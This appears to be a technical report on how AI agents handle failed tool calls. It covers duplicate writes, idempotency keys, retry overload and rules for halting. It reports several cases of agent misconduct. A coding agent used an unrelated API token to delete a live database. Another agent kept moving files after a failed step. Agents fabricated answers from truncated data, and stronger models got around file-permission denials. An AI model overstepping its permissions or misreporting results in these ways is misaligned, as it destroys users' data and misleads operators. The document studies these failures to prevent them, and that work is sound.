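One of the simulated social media platforms had no way to list posts, so an agent could not check whether a post had gone out. In faults where the service had still executed the call, frontier models duplicated these uncheckable writes in 13% of episodes. For non-idempotent writes, whose effect repeats with each call, the rate was 28% when the agent could read current data and 31% when the data lagged.

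The agents that could not check usually asked the simulated on-call operator. Those that could check relied on a readback that did not show the effect, and sent the call again. The lag caused only part of the harm, since up-to-date reads also missed calls still in progress. It mattered when the reply was lost. Among agents that read before repeating in that case, 13.4% created a duplicate with a lagging read path, compared with 0.8% with an up-to-date one.

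The 13% figure comes from a single simulated platform where the operator always knew the truth, so the comparison might look different with a slow or badly informed operator. When Li removed all statements about how far reads lag behind from the tool descriptions, duplicates rose from 22% to 34%. This suggests that the description of the tool used for the customer activation should include that lag.

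### What the harness can and cannot prevent

Li ran the same faults in three commercial or widely used harnesses. The duplicate rate was 29% in GitHub Copilot CLI, 30% in Hermes and 26% in Codex CLI, against 27% in the minimal harness. Li restricted them all to the sandbox's tools and gave them the same introductory text, which removed some of their usual differences. Even so, switching harness probably won't prevent duplicates.

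The hidden retry layer described earlier automatically repeated actions inside the harness before the model could check, which removed most of the difference between the models. GPT-6 Sol's exactly-once success fell from 79% to 51%, close to the 48% of the weakest model in that comparison.

A narrower layer retried calls only after rate limits and "service unavailable" errors, which in the sandbox always meant that the service had not executed the call. It left success rates almost unchanged. A harness can therefore retry calls automatically after some errors, provided the operator has confirmed that the service returns those errors only when it has not executed the call.

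Li also tested a "guard" between the agent and its tools. It attached keys where the service accepted them, checked before any identical repeat, and notified the model when an outcome was unknown. It helped the weakest model most, raising its exactly-once success from 59% to 76%. For GPT-6 Sol, however, late-commit duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. Because the model had been told that the guard would verify before any identical retry, it asked for help less often and retried more, but the guard's readback could not detect a call in flight either.

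Li simulated a perfect guard with access to the hidden state of every call, including those still in flight, and even that reached only 87%. Nearly all of the remaining duplicates were double deliveries on writes that accepted no key.

### Waiting compared with keys

If a service has no keys, the agent can wait before it checks. In 1,904 episodes, Li tested harness rules that delayed a repeated call until a set time after the original, plus the documented read lag. The harness then read the record before allowing the repeat. In one version, late calls always landed after 90 seconds. In the other, the delay ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, and very long delays were fairly common. The table shows the share of episodes with exactly one effect and the average simulated time per episode.

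| Method | Fixed delay: success | Fixed delay: time | Heavy-tailed delay: success | Heavy-tailed delay: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added rule | 39% | 2.9 min | 34% | 2.8 min |
| Wait 1 minute | 43% | 3.2 min | 42% | 2.9 min |
| Wait 2 minutes | 99% | 3.8 min | not tested | not tested |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% | 6.2 min | 67% | 6.1 min |
| Wait 15 minutes | not tested | not tested | 71% | 14.3 min |
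| Wait 1 hour | not tested | not tested | 84% | 49.9 min |
| Keys on every write | 91% | 0.9 min | 92% | 0.9 min |
| Keys on every write, with the guard | 93% | 1.5 min | 94% | 1.5 min |

A two-minute wait did better than keys when the delay was fixed, but when delays had a heavy tail, even an hour's wait did worse and kept the customer waiting far longer. Waiting is therefore a good method where the service publishes a short limit on its delays and keeps to it, but a poor one where the operator has to guess.

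Li gives two medians for the heavy-tailed delay, about 9 minutes and 6 minutes. The delays are log-uniform, which means that a delay is as likely to fall between one and two minutes as between ten and twenty. The median of such a distribution is the square root of the product of its limits:

$$\sqrt{40 \times 7200} \approx 537 \text{ seconds} \approx 9 \text{ minutes}$$

Nine minutes is therefore correct for the distribution. The other figure is probably the median of the delays that Li's program actually drew, since half of those were five minutes or less. The published percentages would fit a sample of 34 delays, which is about the number of different calls to which Li attached a fault. A sample that small can differ noticeably from the distribution by chance. A five-minute wait covered 50% of the sampled delays but should cover only 39% under the distribution, so the 67% success rate for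 that wait is probably somewhat too high. The success rate for the one-hour wait is probably too low, because that wait covered 82% of the sampled delays and should cover 87%.

Li chose the shape of the distribution, and real services may have shorter or longer tails. But if the delay has no upper limit, any fixed wait will be too short for some calls.

### How keys fail

In the sandbox's normal setup, only two of eleven kinds of non-idempotent write accepted an idempotency key. When Li made all eleven accept one, agents attached keys in 98% of episodes without being told to, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. When the guard also attached keys, 99% of episodes had exactly one effect.

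Under late commits, agents repeated a call with its original key 432 times and never created a duplicate. In another 56 cases, the first attempt had no key, and 68% of these ended in a duplicate. Adding a key to the retry cannot help, because the service cannot connect it to the first call. In two more cases, the agent changed the key for the retry, for instance by appending "-retry1", and both produced duplicates. Li recommends that the harness fix one key for each intended action and overwrite any other key the model supplies on a retry.

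The way the harness creates the key also matters. Mansoor and colleagues compute it as a hash, a short code calculated from other data:

$$k = \text{hash}(\text{agent\_id}, \text{action\_type}, \text{payload}, \text{timestamp\_bucket})$$

The payload is the content of the request, and the timestamp bucket is the time rounded to some interval, such as an hour. Mansoor and colleagues intend every attempt at the same action to carry the same key, but if the harness recalculates the key for each attempt, it may get a different one. A call at 10:59 and a retry at 11:01 could fall into different buckets. A language model may also reword the welcome message before retrying. That changes the payload and therefore the key, so the customer receives two messages. The harness should calculate the key once, before the first attempt, and store it. If the model then rewords the message, a service that compares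 contents will refuse the second version.

The opposite mistake is to give two separate actions the same key. If a customer cancels and signs up again within the same hour, the formula may produce the same key again, and the service would treat the new activation as a repeat and ignore it.

Keys also expire. Stripe may delete a key once it is at least 24 hours old, and then treats a request that reuses it as new. Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* gives a window of only 30 minutes, so an agent that waited an hour before retrying, as in Li's longest test, would no longer be protected against duplicates there. Even a quick retry can be unsafe if the first call is delayed. Suppose the second activation call succeeds after one minute, while the first sits in a queue and reaches the service's key check after 40 minutes. With a 30-minute window, the key has expired by then, and the service activates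 the customer again. Neither experiment tested expiry. The RetryBench prompt specified that keys would last 24 hours, but its simulator had no clock.

A service may also ignore a key without returning an error. In LIMBO, one social media platform used the key while the others discarded it, and the tool's description explained this. Jena and colleagues warn that a client cannot assume a server will use a key unless the client knows beforehand that it will.

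### Services without keys

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol. According to the US National Security Agency's security guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the protocol does not directly enforce idempotency, and developers may implement idempotency badly or overlook it. A server can label a tool as idempotent, but Li notes that the label is only advisory.

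The protocol gives each request an ID number, but this does not work as a key because the client can send the same call again under a new number, such as when a server needs more input. *Streamable HTTP* (2026), which sets the Model Context Protocol's rules for calls over the web, also does not let a client resume a broken reply stream. It treats a closed stream as a cancellation, which may again come too late to stop the action.

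Some actions are safe to repeat even without a key. In LIMBO, a second refund of the same charge returns an error, and repeating an "upsert", which inserts a row or updates the existing one, leaves a single row. Frontier models created no duplicates on such writes. The activation would be this kind of action if it only set the status to "active". Repeating it could still do harm if something else had changed the record in the meantime. For example, a late or repeated call might reactivate a customer whom the fraud filter had just suspended.

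A conditional write reduces this danger. The agent asks the service to set the status to "active" only if it is currently "inactive". If both activation calls include this condition, and the service checks the status and opens the subscription in one indivisible step, the second call to arrive has no effect. The condition also prevents the calls from reactivating a suspended customer, provided that "suspended" is a separate status from "inactive".

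If none of this is available, the agent can check before it retries, as Mansoor and colleagues propose. They acknowledge that without a key this leaves "a small window" in which duplicates can occur. The window's length depends on how long the service can hold a call. In Li's late-commit test it was 90 seconds, and frontier models created a duplicate in more than half of the episodes. If an activation opens a subscription and has no key, condition or known time limit, the RetryBench rule does not permit a retry, and the agent should halt.

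## What goes wrong when an agent carries on

A duplicate subscription is one of the milder results of carrying on after a failed check. An agent may also build on a step that never happened, or take more drastic action than anyone asked for to get past an error. Some of the worst failures involve no retry, and in others the agent never sees an error.

### Building on a step that never happened

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, on a Windows computer. Gupta's own report is the origin of all the published accounts. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) summarises it, and programmers picked it apart in a Hacker News discussion copied on the site frontpage. The sequence was roughly this:

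1. Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and to move the files in it to a folder called "anuraag_xyz project".
2. The agent answered, correctly, that it could not rename the folder it was in. It proposed creating a new folder alongside and moving the files there.
3. The agent ran the command that creates a folder. According to Gupta the command failed, but the agent continued as if the folder existed.
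4. The agent ran a command to move every file into the new folder, and then moved the remaining subfolders.
5. Gupta could not find the new folder and asked the agent to put everything back. The agent could not find the files either, and the original folder was now empty.

The agent should have stopped between steps 3 and 4. A failed attempt to create a folder does no damage, and listing the parent folder would have shown whether the new folder was there. Gupta also blames the missing readback. But the agent may not have been able to do one, because it repeatedly told Gupta that it could see only the files inside the project folder, and the destination was outside. If so, its inability to inspect the destination was a good reason not to move files there.

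How the files disappeared is less clear. According to Gupta, when the destination folder doesn't exist, the Windows "move" command treats its name as a new file name, so each file would have taken the same name and overwritten the one before. Gupta admitted to having "almost zero knowledge" of the Windows tool and to writing the technical analysis with the help of AI. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* repeats that all but one file were overwritten, but its only filed report is the WinBuzzer article, so it adds no independent confirmation.

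Several commenters on frontpage doubted the explanation. One wrote that Windows refuses to move several files to a single file name and returns an error. Another pointed out that overwriting would have left one file with the folder's name, but that the later listing showed no such file. A third guessed that the harness had blocked the move out of the project folder and deleted the originals anyway. The case is therefore decent evidence that an agent carried on after a failed step, though what Windows did next is uncertain.

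The same discussion includes a simple protection, which is to end the destination folder's name with a slash when moving a file. On both Windows and Linux, the move then fails if the folder doesn't exist, instead of silently renaming a single file. The second command therefore fails unless the first one worked, even if the agent never checks.

The customer task allows a similar protection. If the activation call requires the ID that the service returns when it creates the record, a failed creation leaves the agent without an ID, and the activation can't go ahead. An agent that instead searches for the customer by name loses this protection.

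### Widening the action to get past an obstacle

PocketOS makes the software that car rental businesses use for bookings and payments. On Friday 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives the founder's account of what followed:

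1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that some login details did not match.
2. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume, the disk that holds a database, at the hosting company Railway.
3. It looked for an API token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to manage web domains.
4. It sent Railway a single delete request with the token. The volume held the live database, and Railway deleted it at once.

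The deletion took nine seconds. The credential mismatch had changed nothing, so the agent could have reported it and left everything intact. Instead it responded to a login problem with a deletion, using credentials nobody had given it for that purpose. The agent was working in staging, but the deletion also affected production, apparently by mistake. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked.

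Crane calls this answer a confession. The answer is useful as a list of what the agent did, because the record of its calls was still in the model's prompt. The stated reasons are weaker evidence of why it acted, because the model wrote them afterwards in reply to an accusation. A commenter on frontpage made the same objection to another user, who had asked Claude why it deleted some files.

PocketOS had rules against this sort of thing. The agent's answer quotes one that forbids destructive git commands (git manages versions of code) unless the user explicitly asks for them. Crane reads this as a safety rule that the agent broke. The agent did break it in spirit, but the quoted rule covers git commands, and deleting a volume is not one. A limit on retries would not have helped either, because the agent did not repeat anything.

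Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree on the request and the immediate deletion but differ on much of the rest.

| | Crane | Abdelwahab |
|---|---|---|
| The token | Gave full access, because Railway had no way to limit a token | Gave full access, because it covered the whole account; narrower tokens existed, but the menu did not make the choice obvious |
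| Undoing a deletion | Impossible | Impossible through the API, but possible for 48 hours in the dashboard |
| The backups | On the same volume, and deleted with it | Separate disaster backups existed offsite; the deletion made backups look unavailable |
| The data | The last three months lost | Recovered |

Accounts of what happened to the data differ mostly because they were written at different times. Crane first wrote roughly 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway could not yet say whether recovery was possible. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Crane's 27 April update, which said that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full. Many people probably still know only the first account.

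Both seem partly right about the tokens. Railway offered tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, so a token for staging alone would presumably have stopped the request. But Crane needed a token limited by type of action, one that could change domains but not delete disks, and Abdelwahab doesn't mention an ordinary token of that kind. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* also describes the token used as broadly scoped.

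The incident caused harm despite the recovery. On the Saturday, people arrived to pick up rental cars and the businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API, and it now delays the deletion of backups too. Somebody would now have two days to notice a mistake like this one, which took nine seconds.

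There may be other cases like it. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, Railway customer johanstivenrengifo reported asking the company's built-in agent to analyse a connection error. According to the post, the agent deleted the database and its disk, then set up an empty one. Nobody has confirmed this publicly, and it conflicts with Abdelwahab's statement that Railway's own agent submits every destructive operation for the user's review.

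This behaviour is hard to train or test away because it counts as success on many tasks. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* includes 24 tasks in which the operating system refuses access to a file. The researchers normally stopped agents from changing the file's permissions. When they lifted this restriction, DeepSeek-V4, a reasoning model, got the right result in 81.9% of runs, up from 9.7%. The much weaker Llama-3.1-8B rose only from zero to 4.2%.

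Unlocking the file is a clever repair in a test sandbox, but on a live system somebody may have locked it on purpose, and the "permission denied" message is the same either way. The comparison also suggests that stronger models may be more prone to this kind of failure because they are better at finding ways around obstacles.

### Accepting incomplete data

In both incidents something visibly failed, but a tool can also report success and return only part of the data. The main experiment in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* covers both situations. Its agents worked with real files, small databases, a local web server and a command line. The researchers made one tool fail at a chosen point in each of 30 tasks, using nine kinds of fault, and ran 2,100 such episodes with four models.

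Another model then compared each final answer with the truth. An answer counted as a fabrication if the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact, and as an honest failure if the agent reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result.

| Model | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% |
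| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% |

DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were correct about equally often, but Haiku fabricated more than three times as often. An operator who compared the two only on completed tasks would miss this difference.

The kind of fault also mattered. Fabrication occurred in 38.3% of runs when a tool returned a shortened but plausible result, compared with 15.3% when the operating system denied access. Of the runs where access was denied, 78.1% ended in an honest failure. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent added them up correctly and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750. "Fabrication" is perhaps a harsh word, since the agent invented nothing, but the answer misleads its reader just as much.

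The 38.3% probably understates the risk. In about 100 of the 324 runs with this fault, either the agent never made the affected call or the call returned something that could not be shortened, such as a single row. If none of the fabrications came from those runs, the rate among the others would be about 56%.

The researchers kept the point of failure fixed and changed only what the tool returned, to separate the content of a reply from the way it failed. Partial data led to fabrication in 35.2% of runs, an empty result in 19.8% and an explicit denial in 16.0%. The kind of fault explained 6.1% of the variance in fabrication and the model 3.8%, which fits the researchers' conclusion that the fault matters more than the model. But most of the variation had other sources, perhaps the tasks themselves.

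#### Is retrying the main danger?

The researchers counted how often agents repeated the same visibly failing call when retrying could never fix the fault. Fabrication was associated with fewer repeats, the opposite of what one might expect if agents fabricated because they had retried many times and were running out of steps.

| Retries of the failing call | Runs | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
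|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1,322 | 45.1% | 20.7% | 34.3% |
| 2 | 84 | 19.0% | 11.9% | 69.0% |
| 3 or more | 129 | 10.9% | 7.0% | 82.2% |

This doesn't mean that retrying protects against fabrication, because the rows contain different mixes of faults. A shortened result counts as a successful call, so an agent that receives one has nothing to retry, and its run usually falls in the first row. That row therefore contains most of the runs with shortened results, the most misleading fault. The later rows contain more runs with denied access, which agents tend to report honestly however often they retry. Among the denied-access runs alone, the fabrication rate stayed between 11% and 15% regardless of the number of retries.

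The agents that kept retrying also got much less done. Only 10.9% of runs with three or more retries ended correctly, as expected when the call can never succeed. Some of those agents might have found another source for the data if they had stopped retrying sooner.

These tasks mostly involve reading data, so the results do not apply to duplicate writes of the kind Li measured. They do show that counting retries is a poor way to catch wrong answers. When a call returned shortened or garbled results, agents repeated it at most once in 554 of 609 runs, so a rule such as "halt after three failed attempts" would hardly ever have triggered. Of those 554 runs, 27.8% ended in fabrication.

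Suppose an agent has to activate all 40 customers on a list, but the tool returns only the first 20. The agent activates those 20, reads back each record and finds them all active. Every check passes, but the other 20 customers are still inactive. To catch this, the check has to compare the number of customers activated with a total from another source, such as a count that the database computes separately.

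#### A monitor for wrong answers

The researchers also tested whether a second model could catch the errors. Their monitor, running on the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, starts watching once an error has appeared and can then send the agent corrective instructions. Before the agent submits a final answer, the monitor runs up to four checks:

- A program looks for the answer's main values in the tool outputs. If none of them appears there, it rejects the answer.
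- If the answer contains no checkable value, the program asks the agent to restate its result.
- For sums, averages and counts, the program recalculates the result from the rows the agent received.
- In the remaining cases, a language model judges whether the agent has answered a different question from the one it was asked.

The agent can revise a rejected answer once. An earlier version of the check asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones, so it was barely better than rejecting at random.

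The full monitor raised correct results from 45.6% to 56.3% and lowered fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. Part of the improvement may come from adding a stronger model, though the version without the final language-model check did nearly as well on correct results (54.7%) and somewhat worse on fabrication (13.4%). The benefit was uneven, as Haiku gave fewer fabricated answers with the monitor but also 5.7 percentage points fewer correct ones.

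When results were shortened, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The monitor did not intervene in 224 of the 324 such runs, because it acts only after an error and there was none. The program's checks don't help much either, because a total computed from half the rows is consistent with the half the agent received.

Telling the agents never to invent values lowered fabrication after denied access from 15% to 6%, but left it at about 40% for shortened results. An agent can't follow that instruction if it hasn't noticed that something is missing. Reasoning before each action helped more with noticing missing data. Without it, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall and from 38% to 52% on shortened results.

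### Overload from retries

Retries can also harm a service and everyone who uses it, even when each call is safe to repeat. Suppose that the model requests the customer activation up to four times, the harness sends each request up to four times, and the tool's own server makes up to four attempts for each of those. If the activation service is down, one customer produces

$$4 \times 4 \times 4 = 64$$

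calls. Nobody chose 64. Three teams each chose four, which looks modest, and in many cases it is a default. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, mention a plugin for Google's agent framework that retries a failed tool up to three times, which makes four attempts with the first.

In normal operation the multiplication is nearly invisible. If each call fails independently with probability p and there are at most N attempts, attempt number k + 1 takes place only if the first k all failed, which has probability pᵏ. Adding these up gives the average number of calls per action:

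$$E = 1 + p + p^2 + \dots + p^{N-1} = \frac{1 - p^N}{1 - p}$$

| Share of calls that fail | One layer (at most 4 attempts) | Three layers (at most 64 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 3.4 | 10.0 |
| 99% | 3.9 | 47.4 |
| 100% | 4 | 64 |

A test with occasional failures would show no difference between one layer of retries and three. The difference appears when nearly everything fails, which is when the service is least able to handle more traffic. Real failures come in bursts rather than independently, so these cases are more common than an average failure rate suggests.

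#### When the overload outlasts its cause

Retries can even keep a service down after the original fault has gone. Engineers call this a metastable failure. A short disturbance can push the system from a healthy state into an overloaded one, where it stays.

In an invented example with only one layer of retries, a service can process 1,000 calls a second, and agents send it 600 new ones each second. If an agent gets no reply within 30 seconds, it sends the call again, up to four times in total. The service processes calls in the order they arrive, including those whose senders have stopped waiting. Its database then stalls for exactly one minute.

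| Time | Calls arriving per second | Calls processed per second | Queue at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 s | 600 | 0 | 18,000 |
| 30–60 s | 1,200 | 0 | 54,000 |
| 60–90 s | 1,800 | 1,000 | 78,000 |
| 90–120 s | 2,400 | 1,000 | 120,000 |
| After 120 s | 2,400 | 1,000 | grows by 1,400 every second |

When the database recovers, there are 54,000 calls in the queue, so a new call has to wait 54 seconds. Its sender gives up after 30 seconds and sends another. The service now runs at full speed, but its replies arrive after the senders have given up, so it looks as broken from the outside as it did during the stall, even though nothing is left to repair.

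Without retries, the queue would have held 36,000 calls when the database recovered and then shrunk by 400 a second. After 15 seconds, new calls would have received replies in time. With retries, the service doesn't recover until somebody reduces the load. If every agent stopped retrying at 120 seconds, replies would still arrive too late for nearly four more minutes.

Longer pauses between attempts may be enough to get the service through a short stall. But if every call keeps failing, each new one still leads to four attempts, and the load climbs to the same 2,400 a second, only later. Limiting the total number of retries works better. A cap of 10% of new calls would keep the load to at most 660 calls a second, well within what the service can handle. It would also help if the service discarded calls that had waited longer than 30 seconds.

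The overload also causes the late commits that make retries dangerous. Every expired call in the queue still takes effect when its turn comes, so an activation without an idempotency key could open up to four subscriptions. Each readback sent to the overloaded service also lengthens the queue.

Agents make the load from retries harder to predict than conventional programs do. A settings file determines how many attempts the harness makes, but the number the model makes depends on its output, which can vary from run to run. An agent may also try a second tool that calls the same service, and a limit on identical calls would not count this as a retry.

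### How the presentation of an error changes the next action

Without retraining the model, an operator can influence how often it retries. Woo and colleagues tested whether the same error leads to different actions when the harness presents it differently. They used 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and sorted errors by what the agent should do next. It should repeat the request after a temporary failure, correct the request after a faulty argument, and stop and tell the user after being refused access. The tools in these controlled tests only read data, so repeating a call was safe.

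A harness usually returns only the error as the tool's result. In the first study, five of six models shown a temporary failure this way each repeated the call at most 37% of the time, and one of the five never did. When the harness instead removed the failed call from the conversation and described it in a note attached to the user's request, the same five models responded correctly to temporary failures and faulty arguments almost every time.

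This contrasts with Li's results, where agents readily repeated calls. Different models and tasks probably explain much of the difference. Whatever the cause, it seems unwise to treat agents' tendency to retry as a fixed property that one could measure once.

Replacing the failed call with the note had a serious side effect on Llama models, which largely failed to stop after unrecoverable errors. Llama-3.3-70B stopped after 95% of these errors when the harness left the conversation unchanged, but after only 2% when the note replaced the failed call, even though the note included a sentence explaining that retrying would not help and that the model should tell the user. When the harness kept the failed call and put the same note after it in a new user message, the model stopped after 100% of these errors.

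Stronger wording did not fix this. In a follow-up with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, Woo and colleagues added the sentence "Do not call any tool again," and the model stopped in none of 60 cases. With a new user message after the failed exchange, it stopped in 59 of 60. They don't know what inside the model causes this. Among the models other than the two Llamas, the average difference between the two forms was 0.2 percentage points or less.

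An update to the harness that only rearranges the conversation could therefore make an instruction to halt ineffective, even if the operator had tested it carefully. Some harnesses already delete old tool results to save space. The study didn't test exactly that, but it would be worth repeating the halting tests after such a change.

Woo and colleagues then built the better form into the software that runs the model. This software has to recognise errors from their text and attach suitable advice. On ToolMaze, a public benchmark with deliberately broken tools, the success rate after explicit errors rose by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. On a second benchmark, Loud/Quiet, the change made no measurable difference.

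The layer gave the right advice for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors, no advice for 66.3%, and wrong advice for 3.9%. A client program that had the exact type of each fault did better by another 17 to 19 points, although it presented its advice in a less effective place. Identifying the fault may therefore matter more than how the advice is presented, and the tool is usually best placed to identify it.

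In the test most relevant to halting, a coding agent had to fetch data from a service and write a result file. In one version, the service refused access. The test was small, with six tasks for each of the two Qwen models the agent ran on.

| | Qwen3-8B, layer off | Qwen3-32B, layer off | Both models, layer on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to the service per run | 7.7 | 3.8 | 1 |
| Runs that reported the access problem | 67% | 50% | 100% |
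| Runs that wrote a result file anyway | 33% | 50% | 0% |

The agent never received the data, so any result file in this test was fabricated. Without the layer, the agent met the same refusal in every run, but it kept calling the service in some and invented a result in others. One well-placed message stopped both behaviors, at least in these 12 runs.

The layer's advice for temporary errors, however, includes the sentence "Retrying the same call is expected to succeed." For the customer activation, that would push the model towards an unsafe retry. Woo and colleagues recognise the danger and recommend giving this advice only for calls that are safe to repeat. Their software can't determine which calls those are, so the operator has to specify them.

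## How to write the rule for halting

A rule for halting must state exactly which evidence leads to which action. "Stop if something seems wrong" leaves that to the model, and its output may vary between runs. The rule below covers a single action, such as the customer activation, and the harness can run it around the tool call.

```
key = new_key()
send(action, key)
retries = 0

loop:
    result = read_until_clear(time_limit)    # TRUE, ABSENT or UNKNOWN

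    if check_cannot_run or readings_conflict or other_change:  HALT
    if result is TRUE:                                         NEXT STEP
    if irreversible(action) and not key_protects(action):      HALT
    if retries == 2:                                           HALT
    if result is ABSENT or key_protects(action):
        send(action, key)
        retries = retries + 1
    else:                                                      HALT
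```

TRUE means the readback satisfies the condition for the action. ABSENT means the evidence proves that no call so far has taken effect and none still can. Everything else is UNKNOWN, including a readback of "inactive" shortly after a timeout. The line that allows a retry applies the RetryBench rule of Liu and colleagues.

The function `read_until_clear` repeats the readback, with pauses, until it gets TRUE or ABSENT or runs out of time. The time limit should cover the longest time a request can be in flight plus the longest read delay, if the service publishes them. If the service doesn't publish them, reading can't prove absence, and the time limit only sets how long the agent waits for a late confirmation. All retries must also fit within the key's lifetime, which is 30 minutes at Chargebee.

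Four conditions make the agent halt without a retry:

- The check can't run, for instance because the service refuses the readback. Any further change would be blind.
- The readings conflict. For example, the status may be ACTIVE while the activation date is missing. Copies of the data can disagree for a while because of read delay, so only readings from the same source should count as a conflict.
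- Something else has changed, such as the status of a different customer. On a busy system other people's work changes records all the time, so the check should look for unexpected changes made under the agent's own login.
- The action is irreversible and no key protects it. Even a result of ABSENT is not enough here, because nobody could correct the duplicate if the proof turned out to be wrong.

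In the running example, if the service accepts no key and publishes no time limit, the agent reads until its time runs out and then halts. If the service accepts a key, the agent may retry the call up to twice, always with the original key. It checks once more after the last retry, since that retry may have worked. The agent may continue reading after it halts.

### A test of checking before retrying

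Mansoor and colleagues tested a simpler rule of this kind. Their harness checks the state after an ambiguous error and retries only if the check finds that the action did not happen. They compared it with an agent that retries without checking, on the customer activation and invoice tasks. At the highest fault level, a call had a 35% chance of timing out after the harness sent it, a 25% chance of a delayed read, 15% of partial success and 10% of a conflict with another change. At the lowest level, these chances were between 2% and 5%. Each agent ran 25 times per task at each fault level, 300 runs in all, and both agents faced the same sequence of faults.

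| Task and fault level | Success, retry only | Success, check first | Duplicates, retry only | Duplicates, check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

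Duplicates fell in all six rows, and the fall was statistically significant in four. The paper's summary reports significance in all settings, but its table gives p-values of 0.0502 and 0.0622 for the customer task at the low and medium levels. The rise in success was significant only for the customer task at the high level. The agent that checked first also sent idempotency keys, while the other was instructed to leave them out, so the comparison changed two things at once.

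To separate the effects of checking and retrying, Mansoor and colleagues reran the customer task at the medium level with three variants of the agent. The one that only retried succeeded in about 58% of runs and produced duplicates in about 42%. The one that checked and then retried succeeded in about 72% and produced duplicates in about 28%. The one that checked and then stopped, reporting a failure, succeeded in about 80% and produced duplicates in about 20%.

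The sample is probably too small to show that stopping beats retrying, so the safer reading is that allowing a retry after the check made no measurable difference in this test. Mansoor and colleagues don't give the sample size, but the percentages would fit 50 runs per variant, which would make the gap between 80% and 72% four runs. A 95% confidence interval for that gap would then run from about 9 points in favour of retrying to 25 points in favour of stopping. Reliably detecting an 8-point difference would take roughly 440 runs per variant.

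Oddly, the variant that never retried still produced duplicates in a fifth of its runs, and the paper does not explain why. The model may have called the tool again on its own after the harness reported a failure. If so, reporting a failure is not enough to halt the agent, and the harness also has to refuse further calls.

The algorithm as printed also returns "failure" when the check result is still unknown, and after the final retry without checking the result of that retry. In both cases, a person or another program could then repeat an action that has already worked. If the evidence doesn't show whether the action worked, the agent should report "unknown" when it halts.

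### The cost of a duplicate against the cost of a halt

The rule above would also make an agent halt over a harmless action, so an operator may want exceptions. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that after a timeout and a negative readback there is a 40% chance that the effect already exists or will appear later. An unprotected retry would then cause, on average, 0.4 times the harm of a duplicate.

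For the welcome message, a duplicate might do 50 cents' worth of harm in annoyance, so the retry costs 20 cents on average. Halting costs perhaps $6 of somebody's time, which makes the retry much cheaper. For a payment of $500, a duplicate might cost $120 in fees, refunds and an angry phone call, so the retry costs $48. Halting costs the same $6 plus, say, $10 because the payment is late. The agent should halt, and it should keep halting unless the chance of a duplicate falls below

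$$\frac{16}{120} \approx 13\%$$

The comparison slightly favours the retry, because a second call can also time out, and then someone has to investigate anyway.

The operator should make these exceptions in advance. An agent in the middle of a task doesn't have the 40% or $120 figures, and Li's agents were no more careful with irreversible actions than with others. The operator can estimate the percentage by counting how many past calls that timed out still took effect.

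When many calls fail together, halting can also become cheaper than retrying, even for messages. If an outage interrupts 1,000 welcome messages, retrying them all produces about 400 duplicates and $200 of harm. One person can settle all 1,000 cases by investigating the outage once, for perhaps $100.

### How many retries to allow

When a retry is safe, the remaining question is when it stops being useful. As a second illustration, suppose that 20% of faults are permanent, such as a revoked password, and that a temporary fault clears in time for half of all attempts. The first retry works with a probability of 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Every failure after that makes a permanent fault more likely. After n failed retries, the chance that the next one works is

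$$P_n = 0.5 \times \frac{0.8 \times 0.5^n}{0.8 \times 0.5^n + 0.2}$$

| Failed retries so far | Chance that the fault is permanent | Chance that the next retry works | Share of faults already recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 40% | 0% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 40% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 60% |
| 3 | 67% | 17% | 70% |
| 4 | 80% | 10% | 75% |

Two retries recover 60% of all faults, and unlimited retries could recover 80%. The pseudocode therefore limits retries to two, though a different mix of faults would justify a different limit. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent. During a one-minute outage, three retries within one second are closer to a single attempt, so the length of the pauses can matter more than the number of retries.

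#### Retry budgets

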